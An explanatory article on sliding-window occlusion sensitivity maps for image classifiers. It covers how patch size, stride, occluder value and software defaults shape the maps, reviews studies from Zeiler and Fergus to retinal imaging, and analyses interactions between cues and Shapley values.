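# Sliding-window occlusion sensitivity maps for image classifiers

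## How an occlusion map is made

An occlusion sensitivity map, or occlusion map, is a heatmap that shows which parts of an image a classifier relies on. A program covers a small square of the image, runs the classifier again and records how far its score has fallen. It then moves the square a little and repeats the process until the square has passed over the whole image. The method goes back to Zeiler and Fergus, who in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) slid a gray square over photographs to find out whether their network was locating the object or only using its surroundings.

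The method uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it works even when the internals are unknown. The Alan Turing Institute's *Occlusion Sensitivity* page gives the example of covering different areas of a chest X-ray with gray patches to see which areas matter for detecting pneumonia.

The person making an occlusion map chooses the size of the occluding square, how far it moves at each step and what fills it. Different choices can give different maps for the same image and classifier. Repeating the analysis with other settings can show whether a conclusion drawn from the map depends on those choices.

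### What the classifier returns

An image classifier assigns an image to one class from a fixed list. Thoma (2017), in *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*, gives the example of a classifier that sorts images from a self-driving car's camera into paved road, unpaved road and no road.

To reach its single answer, the network first computes a raw score for every class, called a logit, which can be positive or negative. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. For example, if the logits for the three kinds of road are 3, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 23.8, and the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042.

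None of these numbers contains information about where in the picture the evidence lay, which a heatmap is meant to supply. The *API* page of Xplique, a software library of explanation methods, describes the goal for images as highlighting the pixels that contribute most to the model's output. In an occlusion map, a region "contributes" to the score if the score falls when the region is missing.

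### The procedure

Making an occlusion map starts with choosing a patch size, a stride and an occluder value. The patch is a square, p pixels on each side, that covers part of the image. The stride, s, is the number of pixels the patch moves between positions. The occluder value, such as a flat gray, replaces the covered pixels.

1. Run the classifier on the intact image and note the score for the class of interest.
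2. Place the patch in the top left corner and replace the pixels under it with the occluder value.
3. Run the classifier on the altered image, subtract the new score from the intact one, and store the difference in the first cell of a grid.
4. Put the original pixels back, move the patch s pixels to the right, and repeat steps 2 and 3. At the end of a row, go back to the left edge and move down s pixels.
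5. When the patch has run out of room at the bottom right, enlarge the grid to the size of the image and lay it over the image in colour.

Step 4 restores the original pixels each time, so the classifier only runs on images with a single square covered. The map therefore does not measure the effect of covering two distant regions at once.

The number that step 3 stores is the drop. If f(x) is the score on the intact image x, and x′ is the same image with the patch replaced, then

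drop = f(x) − f(x′).

A positive drop means that the covered region supported the class. A drop near zero means that the score hardly depended on the region, at least while everything else stayed visible. A negative drop means that covering the region raised the score. MathWorks' MATLAB tutorial *Understand Network Predictions Using Occlusion* shows both positive and negative drops in a photograph of a cross between a poodle and a cocker spaniel. The classifier, GoogLeNet, has no class for that cross, and its top answer was "miniature poodle" with a probability of only 23%. Covering the dog's head, back or ears lowered the score for miniature poodle, while covering its mouth or legs raised it. MathWorks notes that areas that raise the score when covered are often evidence for another class.

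How many positions are there? On a square image W pixels wide, the patch fits into

floor((W − p)/s) + 1

positions along each side, where floor means rounding down. The patch can travel W − p pixels before its far edge meets the border, it travels in steps of s, and the starting position adds one. At stride 1 the formula reduces to W − p + 1, which is also the width that Thoma gives for the output of an image filter that stays inside the borders. Take an image 224 pixels wide, with p = 15 and s = 10. The formula gives 21 positions per side and 441 in all. Each position needs one forward pass, meaning one run of the classifier on one image, and the intact image needs one more, so the map takes 442.

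The division in that example leaves a remainder, which software packages treat differently. If the program rounds down, the last patch in each row ends at pixel 215, and no patch ever covers the nine columns at the right edge or the nine rows at the bottom. The map has no data there, even though enlarging it puts colour over them. The source code of Captum, a library for PyTorch models, rounds up instead. It adds a 22nd position to each row and column, making 484 positions, and trims the patch where it extends past the border. MathWorks' *occlusionSensitivity* page documents an option in MATLAB's function that centres the first patch on the corner of the image, so that about three quarters of the patch lies outside. The formula does not apply to that layout. Patches along the border also cover less of the image than those in the middle, so a weak response at the edge of the map may partly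 reflect the smaller patch.

### What gets stored at each position

The drop is one of three quantities that people draw, and they look confusingly alike on the page.

Some maps show the remaining probability, f(x′), without subtracting it from the intact score. Zeiler and Fergus plotted this value, and MONAI, an open-source toolkit for medical imaging, returns it. Low values on these maps mark the important regions, the reverse of a map of drops. MONAI's *Visualizations* documentation describes "more negative values" as the sign of importance, but a probability cannot be negative, so this means lower values. For a single class, the two kinds of map carry the same information if the reader also has the intact score. Without it, a remaining probability of 0.30 could be a drop from 0.90 or from 0.32.

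The third kind of map records the most probable label at each position. MONAI returns one alongside the probabilities. A label map can show which class the classifier switches to when a region is covered, which a map of probability drops cannot, but it doesn't show how much the probabilities change. The probability of the top class can halve, from 0.90 to 0.45, without changing the label map if no other class exceeds 0.45, while a change of 0.01 can flip the label if two classes are nearly tied.

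Implementations differ in which score they use for f. Xplique's *Occlusion sensitivity* page defines the drop on the logit, but by default its code uses whatever number the model returns for the class, so a model that ends in a softmax yields drops in probability. Captum likewise uses the output of whatever function the user supplies. MathWorks directs users to the softmax layer for classification, and MONAI applies a softmax itself unless the user switches it off. In MONAI's version 1.3.0 source code, however, the conversion depends on the number of colour channels in the input image. An image with a single channel, such as a grayscale scan, gets a sigmoid, which converts each logit separately, so the class scores need not sum to one.

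A forward pass produces a score for every class, so sliding the patch across the image once is enough to make a map for each class. The MathWorks tutorial shows maps for the top three classes predicted for the photograph of Laika. Her back contributed strongly to the scores for miniature poodle and toy poodle, and her mouth and ears to the score for Tibetan terrier.

### From the grid to the pixels

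Step 4 produces a small grid of score drops, one per patch position, to lay over a much larger image. Each drop is how much the score fell when all the pixels in a patch were hidden at once. To colour individual pixels, the software needs a rule for distributing the drops among them, and two rules are common.

One rule places each drop at the centre of its patch and fills in the pixels between the centres by interpolation. MONAI's 2021 version did this with linear interpolation. The MATLAB function enlarges its grid in a similar way, and MathWorks lists three options: bicubic interpolation, which gives a smooth picture, nearest-neighbour interpolation, which gives visible blocks, and no enlargement. The fine gradations in the smooth picture come from the interpolation, because the classifier ran only at the grid positions.

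The other rule, which Captum uses, gives each pixel the average drop across all the patches that covered it. More recent versions of MONAI use a method between the two rules. They spread each score over its whole patch and then average the overlaps, by default giving the centre of a patch more weight than its edge.

A small example shows how much the choice can matter. Take an image of 8 × 8 pixels, a patch size of 4 and a stride of 2. The formula gives floor((8 − 4)/2) + 1 = 3 positions per side, nine in all. Say the intact image scores 0.90 for its class, and the nine drops are these:

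| Patch covers | Columns 1–4 | Columns 3–6 | Columns 5–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows 1–4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Rows 3–6 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Rows 5–8 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

With the patch in the middle, the score falls by 0.60, from 0.90 to 0.30. The pixel in row 4, column 4 lies under four of the patches, the ones in the top left of the table, so the averaging rule gives it (0.02 + 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.60)/4 = 0.2175. Under the centre rule, nearest-neighbour interpolation gives the same pixel 0.60, because the middle patch has the closest centre. Linear interpolation between the centres gives it about 0.39.

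All three values come from the same ten forward passes. The difference extends beyond one pixel. The highest value in the averaged map is 0.235, in rows 5 and 6 of columns 3 and 4, because averaging always mixes the large drop in the middle with smaller neighbouring drops. A threshold of 0.3 would mark a clear region in the middle of the centre-rule map but no pixels in the averaged map. Both maps place the evidence near the middle of the image, but their peaks differ in strength and, slightly, in position.

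The plotting command in the MathWorks examples stretches its colours over the range of values in each map, so the largest drop in score appears equally red whether it is 0.02 or 0.60. Without a colour scale, a heatmap shows where the score dropped most but not by how much.

### The settings that come with the software

Anyone who makes an occlusion map chooses a patch size, a stride and an occluder value, knowingly or not, because a person who leaves them alone gets the choices of whoever wrote the software. These are the documented defaults of four packages (for MATLAB, the settings that go by the name "auto"):

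| Software | Patch size | Stride | Occluder value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATLAB (MathWorks) | 20% of the input size | 10% of the input size | mean of each colour channel |
| MONAI 1.5.0 | 16 pixels | overlap of 0.6, so about 6 pixels | fades smoothly to 0 at the centre of the patch |
| Xplique 1.0.1 | 3 pixels | 3 pixels | 0 |
| Captum | none: the user must give one | 1 pixel | 0 |

On an image 224 pixels wide, MATLAB's patch is 45 pixels across and covers about 4% of the picture. Xplique's covers nine pixels, an area 225 times smaller. The two seem unlikely to reveal the same thing about a photograph, since one can hide a dog's whole head and the other perhaps the glint in its eye. Xplique's default stride equals its patch size, so its patches lie edge to edge and the two rules for sharing out drops give nearly the same result. The usage example on the same page uses a patch of 10 pixels,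 a stride of 2 and an occluder value of 0.5 instead of the defaults. In XAITK, another explanation library, *SlidingWindowStack* defaults to a patch of 50 pixels and a stride of 20.

Captum is the only one of the four implementations that requires the user to choose a patch size. It also does not allow a stride larger than the patch, because that would leave strips of the image that no patch covers.

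The colour that a zero in the last column represents depends on how the user prepared the image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a patch of zeros is black. Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average of the training images from every input, which makes 0 the average colour at that position. Two people who both report an occluder value of 0 may therefore have used patches of different colours.

Defaults also change between releases, and both MONAI and Xplique have newer versions than those in the table. *What’s new in 1.6.0* describes the newer MONAI version. In 2021, MONAI used a 15-pixel patch, a stride of 1 and the mean of the image as the occluder value. By version 1.3.0, it used a 16-pixel patch with a smooth fade and an overlap of 0.25, which gives a step of 12 pixels. By version 1.5.0, the overlap had risen to 0.6, which roughly halved the step. With their default settings, these three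 versions would produce different occlusion maps from the same scan and classifier.

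## What single-image demonstrations showed, in 2014 and in medicine

Zeiler and Fergus published their occlusion experiment in a 2013 preprint and a 2014 conference paper. In both, they described the patch only as a gray square and did not give its size or the stride, so nobody can reproduce the maps exactly or tell how much they depend on the patch size.

### The gray square and three photographs

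Zeiler and Fergus could not tell from accuracy alone whether their network used the object or only its surroundings. A classifier could learn to answer "boat" whenever a photograph contains water and still be right about most boats. Covering parts of the picture with a square can expose this, because the classifier's score for "boat" should stay high when the square hides the boat and drop when it hides the water.

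Zeiler and Fergus used a convolutional network as their classifier. The first layer of such a network passes small filters over the image, and each later convolutional layer passes filters over the output of the layer before it. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Their network had five convolutional layers, with 256 feature maps in the fifth, followed by layers that combined these maps into probabilities for 1,000 classes. They trained it on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled images.

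They slid the gray square over three test photographs, whose correct labels were Pomeranian, car wheel and Afghan hound. For each photograph they picked the feature map in layer 5 that responded most strongly to the intact image. They then drew four pictures:

- the total activity in that feature map for each position of the square
- the image structure that excites the feature map, which they reconstructed by running the network's operations in reverse
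- the probability of the correct class for each position of the square
- the most probable class for each position of the square

In the Pomeranian photograph, the strongest feature map responded to the dog's face. Covering the face with the square reduced both the activity in that map and the probability of "Pomeranian". The top label stayed "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the face and left a ball in the photograph visible.

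In the car photograph, the strongest feature map responded to the text on the car, but the probability of "car wheel" fell most when the gray square covered the wheel. In the third photograph, which contains several objects, the strongest feature map responded to faces, while the probability of "Afghan hound" depended on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus explain that the classifier uses multiple feature maps. They had tracked only one of the 256, and the one with the strongest response need not matter most for the class. A map of where a feature responds can therefore highlight a different region from a map of where covering the image lowers the class probability, even with the same image and square.

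The three photographs only partly answer the original question, because they show that the network uses the object but not whether it also uses the surroundings. In each photograph, covering the object lowered the probability of the correct class, which would not happen if the network used only the surroundings. But a lawn or a street may fill most of a photograph, and a small square leaves nearly all of it visible wherever it goes, so a map can look flat over a background that does affect the score. Zeiler and Fergus allow for this when they conclude that the network is highly sensitive to local structure and "is not just using broad scene context".

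"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" describes the drops in probability as significant but gives no numbers, so the reader has to estimate them from the colours. The colour scale stops at 0.25 for the Afghan hound, and at 0.7 and 0.9 for the other two photographs. The network therefore never gave the hound a high probability, wherever the square was. The legend of that photograph's label map lists ten classes, including Irish setter, fur coat and mortarboard. Because the leading class had such a low probability, the variety of labels may come more from small differences in probability between classes than from ten different pieces of evidence.

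The activity maps also served as a check on the reconstructions, because running a network in reverse can produce a plausible but wrong picture of what excites a feature map. Covering the region that appeared in the reconstruction caused a strong drop in the feature map's activity, and Zeiler and Fergus took this as validation of the other reconstructions in the paper. They directly tested one feature map in each of three photographs.

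### Five dogs with the same part covered

The 2013 preprint contains another occlusion experiment, which Zeiler and Fergus left out of the 2014 paper. They placed the patch on chosen parts of dogs' faces instead of sliding it across the image. They wanted to test whether the network treats, say, one dog's left eye like another's, although nothing in its design matches up parts between images.

They took five random photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part of the face in each. For every photograph they computed the features in a given layer with and without the mask, and subtracted:

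ε = x − x′

Here x is the list of feature values for the intact image, and x′ the list for the masked one. They kept only the signs of the differences, which record whether each feature fell, rose or stayed the same. Then they compared the signs for every pair of dogs and counted the mismatches (the Hamming distance). For example, if covering the left eye gives the signs +, −, 0, + for one dog and +, +, 0, + for another, the signs differ for one feature in four, or 0.25. A lower value means that covering the part affects the network more consistently across dogs.

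These are the averages that they report:

| Covered part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

At layer 5, the eyes and nose score lower than random parts of the dog, so Zeiler and Fergus conclude that the network establishes some correspondence between parts. At layer 7, the four values are nearly equal, and Zeiler and Fergus suggest this may be because the upper layers distinguish between breeds.

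The five dogs give only ten pairs, and the evidence is stronger for the eyes than for the nose. At layer 5, the range for the nose (0.062 to 0.096) overlaps the range for random parts, which starts at 0.090. Zeiler and Fergus do not explain what the ± values represent.

There may also be a simpler reason for the gap at layer 5. Each of the 256 feature maps there is a grid of 6 × 6 cells, so features keep their place in the image. The left eyes in five frontal portraits are probably in roughly the same place, so covering them disturbs the same cells. If the random masks fell in different places from dog to dog, which the preprint does not specify, they would disturb different cells and produce more disagreement even in a network that did not match up eyes at all. Layer 7 has no such grid, and the gap there almost vanishes. Covering the same randomly chosen position in all five photographs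 would have been a better control.

### What excites a single unit

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used sliding occlusion to study individual units, or artificial neurons, in two networks of the same design. One was trained on ImageNet to classify objects, and the other was trained on 2.4 million photographs to classify 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries.

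A network's design determines each unit's receptive field, the square of image pixels that can affect the unit. Zhou and colleagues wanted to measure the part of that square that affects the unit in practice.

1. Run 200,000 images through the network and select those that excite the unit most.
2. Make about 5,000 copies of each selected image, each with a patch of 11 × 11 random pixels at a different position, with a stride of 3.
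3. Run the copies through the network and record how far the unit's activation changes from its value on the intact image. This gives one map per image.
4. Shift each map so that the place where the unit responded most strongly is at the centre, and average the maps.

The count in step 2 matches the formula for patch positions. An image 224 pixels wide fits 72 positions per side, or 5,184 in all.

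The table gives the side of the receptive field in pixels for five layers, from the lowest to the highest.

| Layer | Calculated | Measured, scene network | Measured, object network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 |

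In the lowest layer, the measured and calculated receptive field sizes almost agree. In the highest layer, a unit in the scene network could respond to a square 195 pixels wide, but the measured square was only about 72 pixels wide, or 14% of the area. Both networks show the same pattern, although they were trained on different photographs.

These averages are better evidence than a single map because averaging reduces the effect of background details that matter in only one image and preserves whatever matters in most of them. But the measurements all come from one patch size. An 11-pixel patch can affect a unit as soon as it overlaps the edge of the region that matters, so the measured region may include a margin whose width depends on the patch size.

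Zhou and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise what the units responded to. For each unit, they took the 60 images with the strongest response, cut them down to the regions that excited the unit, and showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers named the common theme and marked the images that did not fit it. To catch careless answers, Zhou and colleagues added three images that the workers had to reject. For about 60% of the units in each layer, more than 75% of the images fitted the theme. In the higher layers, the themes were more often objects and scenes than simple colours and lines.

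Another experiment in the same paper indicates how often a scene classifier depends on particular objects. Zhou and colleagues took photographs in which people had outlined the objects and removed one object at a time, always the one whose loss least reduced the score for the correct class, until the network misclassified the scene. The bed remained at the end in 87% of the bedrooms, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. Bookcases remained in 96% of the bookstores. Unlike a sliding patch, this procedure removes several regions together. Its results are percentages over many photographs.

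### Retinal scans and other medical images

Doctors already know where many diseases appear in medical images, so they can often check an occlusion map against that knowledge. One example is macular degeneration, which damages central vision. Ophthalmologists look for it with optical coherence tomography (OCT), which makes cross-sectional images of the retina. The University of Washington's *Deep learning is effective for the classification of OCT images* (2017) describes a network that separates scans of eyes with the disease from normal ones. The researchers used occlusion to see which areas the network relied on, and those areas corresponded to known pathology.

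A match between the heatmap and the expected location of disease makes it less likely that the network is using an irrelevant mark on the scan. But a reader who knows where the disease should be can easily find a match in a blurry heatmap, so scoring the map against areas that specialists have marked is a stricter test.

*Differentiating localized autoimmune pancreatitis and pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma using endoscopic ultrasound images* also relies on visual judgement. The researchers trained networks to tell an inflammation of the pancreas from a cancer, made occlusion maps with Captum for examples of each disease, and concluded from the maps that their network had picked out areas related to the lesions. Their description of the method omits the patch size, which Captum requires the user to choose. They describe blue pixels as irrelevant to the prediction, but this may be wrong. Captum's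 values are drops in the score and can be negative, so if blue marks the lowest values in a map, covering the bluest pixels may have raised the score.

*Multi-stage glaucoma classification using pre-trained convolutional neural networks and voting-based classifier fusion* makes even less use of its map. It explains how occlusion works and refers to a map of one image from a public dataset, but that passage draws no conclusion about what the network relied on.

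Choosing the patch size by trial is a reasonable way to get a readable map. *Siamese neural networks for continuous disease severity evaluation and change detection* describes a network that takes two images and returns a single number, the distance between them. At each step, the researchers filled a patch in both images with its own mean brightness and recorded how much the distance changed. The patches were 8 pixels wide for retinal photographs and 32 pixels wide for knee X-rays, with a stride of 8 for both. The researchers chose these sizes as a compromise between spatial detail and noise.

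The larger patch covers 16 times the area of the smaller one. At this stride, a knee pixel away from the border lies under 16 patches, while a retinal pixel lies under only one. Some of the difference in smoothness between the two kinds of map therefore comes from the settings. Maps made with the patch sizes the researchers rejected would also be informative, since a noisier map that highlighted the same place would support the conclusion.

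To judge the severity of disease in one image, they compared it with a pool of normal images, made a map for each comparison and took the median. This limits the effect of a single odd reference image on the map, but not the effect of an unsuitable patch.

#### A map used to find a new sign of disease

*Exploring a Structural Basis for Delayed Rod-Mediated Dark Adaptation* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2020) used occlusion to look for something doctors did not already know. People in the earliest stages of macular degeneration often take longer to regain their sensitivity to dim light after a bright flash. The researchers measured this recovery time in 715 patients, with and without the disease, and trained networks to predict it from OCT scans. They wanted to know which part of the retina the predictions depended on.

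The output was a time rather than a class, so the map shows how many minutes covering each position added to or subtracted from the prediction. The patch was 16 × 6 pixels, filled with the mean of the pixels it covered, and it was centred on each pixel in turn. Lee and colleagues show maps for three scans. From these and other scans in the test set, they concluded that the networks relied on two dark bands, one on each side of the ellipsoid zone, a bright line in the retina. Covering the upper band lengthened the predicted recovery time.

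Lee and colleagues support this conclusion with more than the three maps. They repeated the occlusion with black patches, shuffled pixels and other patch sizes, and report similar results. Their predictions were averages over nine networks with different random starting weights, so the maps do not depend on the quirks of one training run. They also trained separate networks on narrow strips from different parts of the retina and found that strips near the centre gave the best predictions. They connect this with earlier microscope studies that found older people lose rods, the cells for dim light, in the area around the centre. Finally, they compared scans from eyes with short, medium and long recovery times and saw that the dark bands were more blurred in the slower eyes.

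Some of this support is weaker than it sounds. Lee and colleagues judged the maps by eye, and they describe the comparison of patch settings in a few sentences, without measuring how similar the maps were. The lower dark band is visible in the scans used for the maps but not in the three randomly chosen scans shown for comparison. The upper band seems to me better supported. Areas that shortened the predicted recovery time when covered were fainter and less consistent than those that lengthened it. The correlation between predicted and actual recovery times was 0.69 for patients whose scans were not used in training, and they left tests on data from elsewhere to future work.

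#### Cancer and the centre of the retina

Jovovic, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Discrimination of Colorectal Cancer using Retinal Fundus Photographs*, trained a network to separate people with colorectal cancer from people without it, using photographs of the back of the eye. Its AUROC on 240 test photographs was 0.945, where AUROC is the chance that a random patient with cancer gets a higher score than a random person without it. Guessing would give 0.5. They had no known retinal sign of the cancer to compare their maps with.

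Their methods section describes moving a square patch of fixed size and constant fill over a regular grid, but gives no numbers for these settings. They show individual maps for two photographs, one from a person with cancer and one from a person without it, and maps averaged over the correctly classified people in each group. Covering the central retina had the largest effect in both groups. A circle around the macula, the central area used for detailed vision, accounted for 52.1% of the total occlusion effect in people with cancer and 50.9% in people without it.

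A share of about half is hard to interpret because the methods section does not give the size of the circle. If the circle covered half of the retina, a map with no pattern would produce the same result. The nearly equal percentages also give no sign that the network relies on a different place when cancer is present. Jovovic and colleagues had not aligned the photographs with one another, and they say that this alone would be expected to make the averaged maps emphasise the centre. They treat the result as evidence against reliance on uneven lighting at the edges, but not as evidence of where a sign of cancer is located.

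Before averaging the maps, they rescaled each one to run from 0 to 1, so a map with tiny drops counts as much as one with large drops. This problem is greatest for people without cancer, because the maps record changes in the probability of cancer. If that probability is already 0.05, a patch can lower it by at most 0.05, but rescaling stretches even this small change over the full range.

Jovovic and colleagues also used a heatmap method based on the network's internal gradients, and it too highlighted the central retina. When they predicted cancer from age and vascular or heart disease alone, the AUROC was only 0.629, which suggests that the network was not simply picking up differences in age or in vascular or heart disease between the groups. That result concerns what information the photographs contain but does not help to locate it. They also note that the network may have detected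 effects of cancer treatment, which they did not account for.

### From one image to many

An occlusion map of one image can show that covering a region changed the classifier's score. Nothing else differed between the two forward passes, so covering the region caused the change. This is enough to refute a claim that the classifier ignores that region.

Three photographs are too few to establish how often the classifier behaves this way. If a classifier showed the effect in only 37% of images, three images picked at random would still all show it about one time in twenty, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. Zeiler and Fergus do not explain how they chose their three photographs, and even this loose estimate does not apply if a researcher picks the clearest examples.

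Researchers can find out whether other settings give the same result only by repeating the maps with those settings, as Lee and colleagues did, not by adding more images. Preferably, they would publish both versions.

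## What the number at each position measures

A drop is the difference between two scores, so its meaning depends on how the classifier combines the pixels into a score. This calculation is too complicated to write out by hand for a trained network, but a linear score takes only one line of algebra and already produces several features of real occlusion maps.

### A score that adds up its pixels

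Suppose the score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the pixel values:

f(x) = c + Σ wᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the value of pixel i and wᵢ is its weight. Covering a patch P replaces every pixel value in it with the occluder value b. The pixels outside the patch keep their values, so their terms cancel in the subtraction and leave

drop = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − b), summed over the pixels in P.

The drop is the sum of the contributions w(x − b) from the covered pixels. At stride 1, the map is therefore a moving box sum of these contributions over a square of fixed size.

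An occlusion map shows pixels' contributions rather than their weights. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments whose total future value is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. An extra dollar earns far more in the second investment. But someone who has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second gets $105,000 from the first and only $10,000 from the second. Similarly, a pixel with a large weight can have a small contribution if its value is close to b.

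The box sum blurs any detail finer than the patch. If the contributions in a single row of pixels alternate between 1 and 0, a patch two pixels wide always covers one of each. Every drop is therefore 1 and the map is flat, although half of the pixels contribute nothing.

Positive and negative evidence inside one patch can also cancel. Suppose pixel 5 in a row of ten contributes +2, pixel 6 contributes −2 and the others contribute nothing. With a patch one pixel wide, the map shows +2 and −2 side by side. With a patch four pixels wide, the seven drops are 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, −2, 0. The three zeros in the middle come from the positions where the patch covers both pixels. The drop is nonzero only where the patch covers one of them without the other. If each drop is placed at the centre of its patch, the two nonzero values are four pixels apart, although the pixels that cause them are neighbours.

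A pixel that already equals b contributes zero to the drop, whatever its weight. If every pixel under the patch equals b, the occluded image is identical to the original, so the drop is zero for any classifier, linear or not. Covering a dog's black nose with a black patch is therefore a poor way to test whether the classifier uses the nose. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of explanation methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) also note that black pixels are themselves features of an image.

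For a linear score, changing the occluder value from b to b′ changes the drop at each position by (b − b′) times the sum of the weights under the patch. If those weights sum to zero, as they do in a filter that responds only to edges, the occluder value does not affect the drop.

### How far a small object spreads

Because the patch has a width of its own, a small object affects a larger area of the map. Say an object w pixels wide starts at pixel a, well away from the border, and the stride is 1. A patch that starts at pixel k ends at pixel k + p − 1. It touches the object for every k from a − p + 1 to a + w − 1, which makes

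w + p − 1 positions per axis.

It covers the object completely only for k from a + w − p to a, which makes

p − w + 1 positions per axis, provided that the patch is at least as wide as the object.

With a 15-pixel patch, an object 10 pixels wide affects 24 positions per axis, but the patch hides it completely at only 6. In two dimensions, the patch touches a 10-by-10-pixel object at 576 positions and hides it completely at 36, or one in sixteen.

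The width of the bright area on the map depends on how the score responds to partial covering. For an object 10 pixels wide, the area is 24 positions wide if the classifier stops recognising the object as soon as one corner is covered, and 6 positions wide if it recognises the object until every pixel is covered. The size of the bright area is therefore a poor guide to the size of the object. The centre of the area is a more reliable guide to the object's position, at least if the evidence is spread evenly over the object.

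Averaging overlapping patches to draw the map widens the area further, because each affected patch adds its drop to the average at all p pixels along its side. The object can then affect w + 2(p − 1) pixels per axis, or 38 in the example. Experiments on images of tennis balls have measured this kind of spread. The spread can differ between the two axes. Lee and colleagues used a patch 16 pixels wide but only 6 high on retinal scans, so a horizontal band 3 pixels thick would affect 8 rows of their map.

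A stride larger than 1 can skip the few positions where the patch hides the object completely. For a patch of width p and an object of width w, the stride must be no larger than p − w + 1 to guarantee that the map includes at least one of these positions. With a 15-pixel patch and a stride of 10, that guarantee holds only for objects up to 6 pixels wide. For a larger object, the strength of the response may depend on where the object lies relative to the grid.

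### Two cues that interact

In a linear score, a pixel's contribution doesn't depend on the other pixels, but a network can respond to combinations of pixels. For example, a classifier that detects two cues, A and B, might return a score of 1 when either cue is present, or only when both are, and 0 otherwise.

| | Either cue is enough | Both cues are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both visible | 1 | 1 |
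| Score with only A visible | 1 | 0 |
| Score with only B visible | 1 | 0 |
| Score with neither visible | 0 | 0 |
| Drop from covering A | 0 | 1 |
| Drop from covering B | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the two drops | 0 | 2 |

Two cues are redundant if either one is enough to produce the full score. Covering one then leaves the score unchanged, so the map is blank at both positions even though the whole score depends on them. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) warn in *Explaining by Removing* that removing features one at a time may give values near zero to a group of correlated features that matter a great deal together. If the classifier needs both cues, covering either one removes the entire score, and the two drops add up to twice the original score.

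Patch size can change this result. A patch large enough to hide both redundant cues at once produces a drop of 1 where a smaller patch produced 0. A blank region on one map is therefore evidence only that the classifier can do without any single patch-sized piece of it while the rest of the image is visible, and the classifier may still use the region.

Both cases follow from one general formula. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) splits a network's score into the score of the fully covered image, an independent effect for each input variable, and an interaction effect for each set of two or more variables. For two cues, the interaction effect is

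J = f(A and B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither),

where the brackets list the visible cues. If the classifier needs both cues, the independent effects are 0 and J is 1. If either is enough, the independent effects are 1 each and J is −1, which stops the total from exceeding 1.

The paper proves that covering one variable removes its independent effect plus all of every interaction that involves it. For the redundant cues, the total removed is 1 − 1 = 0. For the jointly needed cues, it is 0 + 1 = 1, and the same interaction is counted in full again when the patch moves to the other cue. The overcount grows with the number of cues in the interaction. If a face detector needs an eye, a nose and a mouth together, the drops from covering each in turn sum to three times the score.

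The proof also implies that the drop for a patch includes every interaction involving any pixel under it. The map assigns this total to all of those pixels, so a pixel of blank wall can receive credit for an interaction between an eye and a nose only because it shared a patch with the eye.

Three occlusions are enough to measure an interaction between two regions. Cover A, cover B, and then cover both together. The first two drops minus the third equal J:

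J = drop(A) + drop(B) − drop(A and B).

A negative J suggests redundant cues, and a positive J suggests cues that work together. The two drops can be added only if J is zero. An ordinary occlusion map doesn't include the drop from covering both regions, unless the patch at some position happens to cover both and nothing else that matters.

Ancona and colleagues covered single pixels instead of patches and tested how closely the sum of the individual drops matched the actual drop when the same pixels were removed together. For each image and each n, they sampled 100 random sets of n pixels and computed the correlation between the two quantities. They then averaged the correlations over a thousand images or texts from each dataset. The two quantities are equal by definition at n = 1. The correlation fell as n grew in all their experiments, although for simple models it stayed rather high even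 for medium-sized sets.

They also ranked the pixels in an image of a handwritten zero in two ways, by single-pixel drops and by Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the network's gradient while the image fades in from black. They then removed pixels in the order of each ranking. The ranking by drops lowered the output faster at the start, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients ranking had lowered it further. They attribute this to some pixels that hardly matter alone but matter when several of them disappear together.

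They also proved that no method in their comparison can assign values that add up correctly for every set of pixels unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per pixel cannot record interactions between pixels.

### The Shapley value

Game theorists face a similar problem when they divide a group's earnings among members who depend on one another. Their best-known solution is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. For an image, every cue starts out covered, and the cues are uncovered one at a time. A cue's Shapley value is the average rise in the score when that cue is uncovered, taken over all possible orders.

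When two cues are added one at a time, the first adds 1 to the score and the second adds 0 if either cue is enough, and the reverse holds if the classifier needs both. Each cue comes first in one of the two possible orders, so its Shapley value, the average over both orders, is one half in either case. The two values sum to 1, the difference between the scores of the full and empty images, and Shapley values sum to this difference for every model. The Shapley value divides the interaction J equally among the cues involved, whereas occlusion assigns all of J to each.

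With d cues, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

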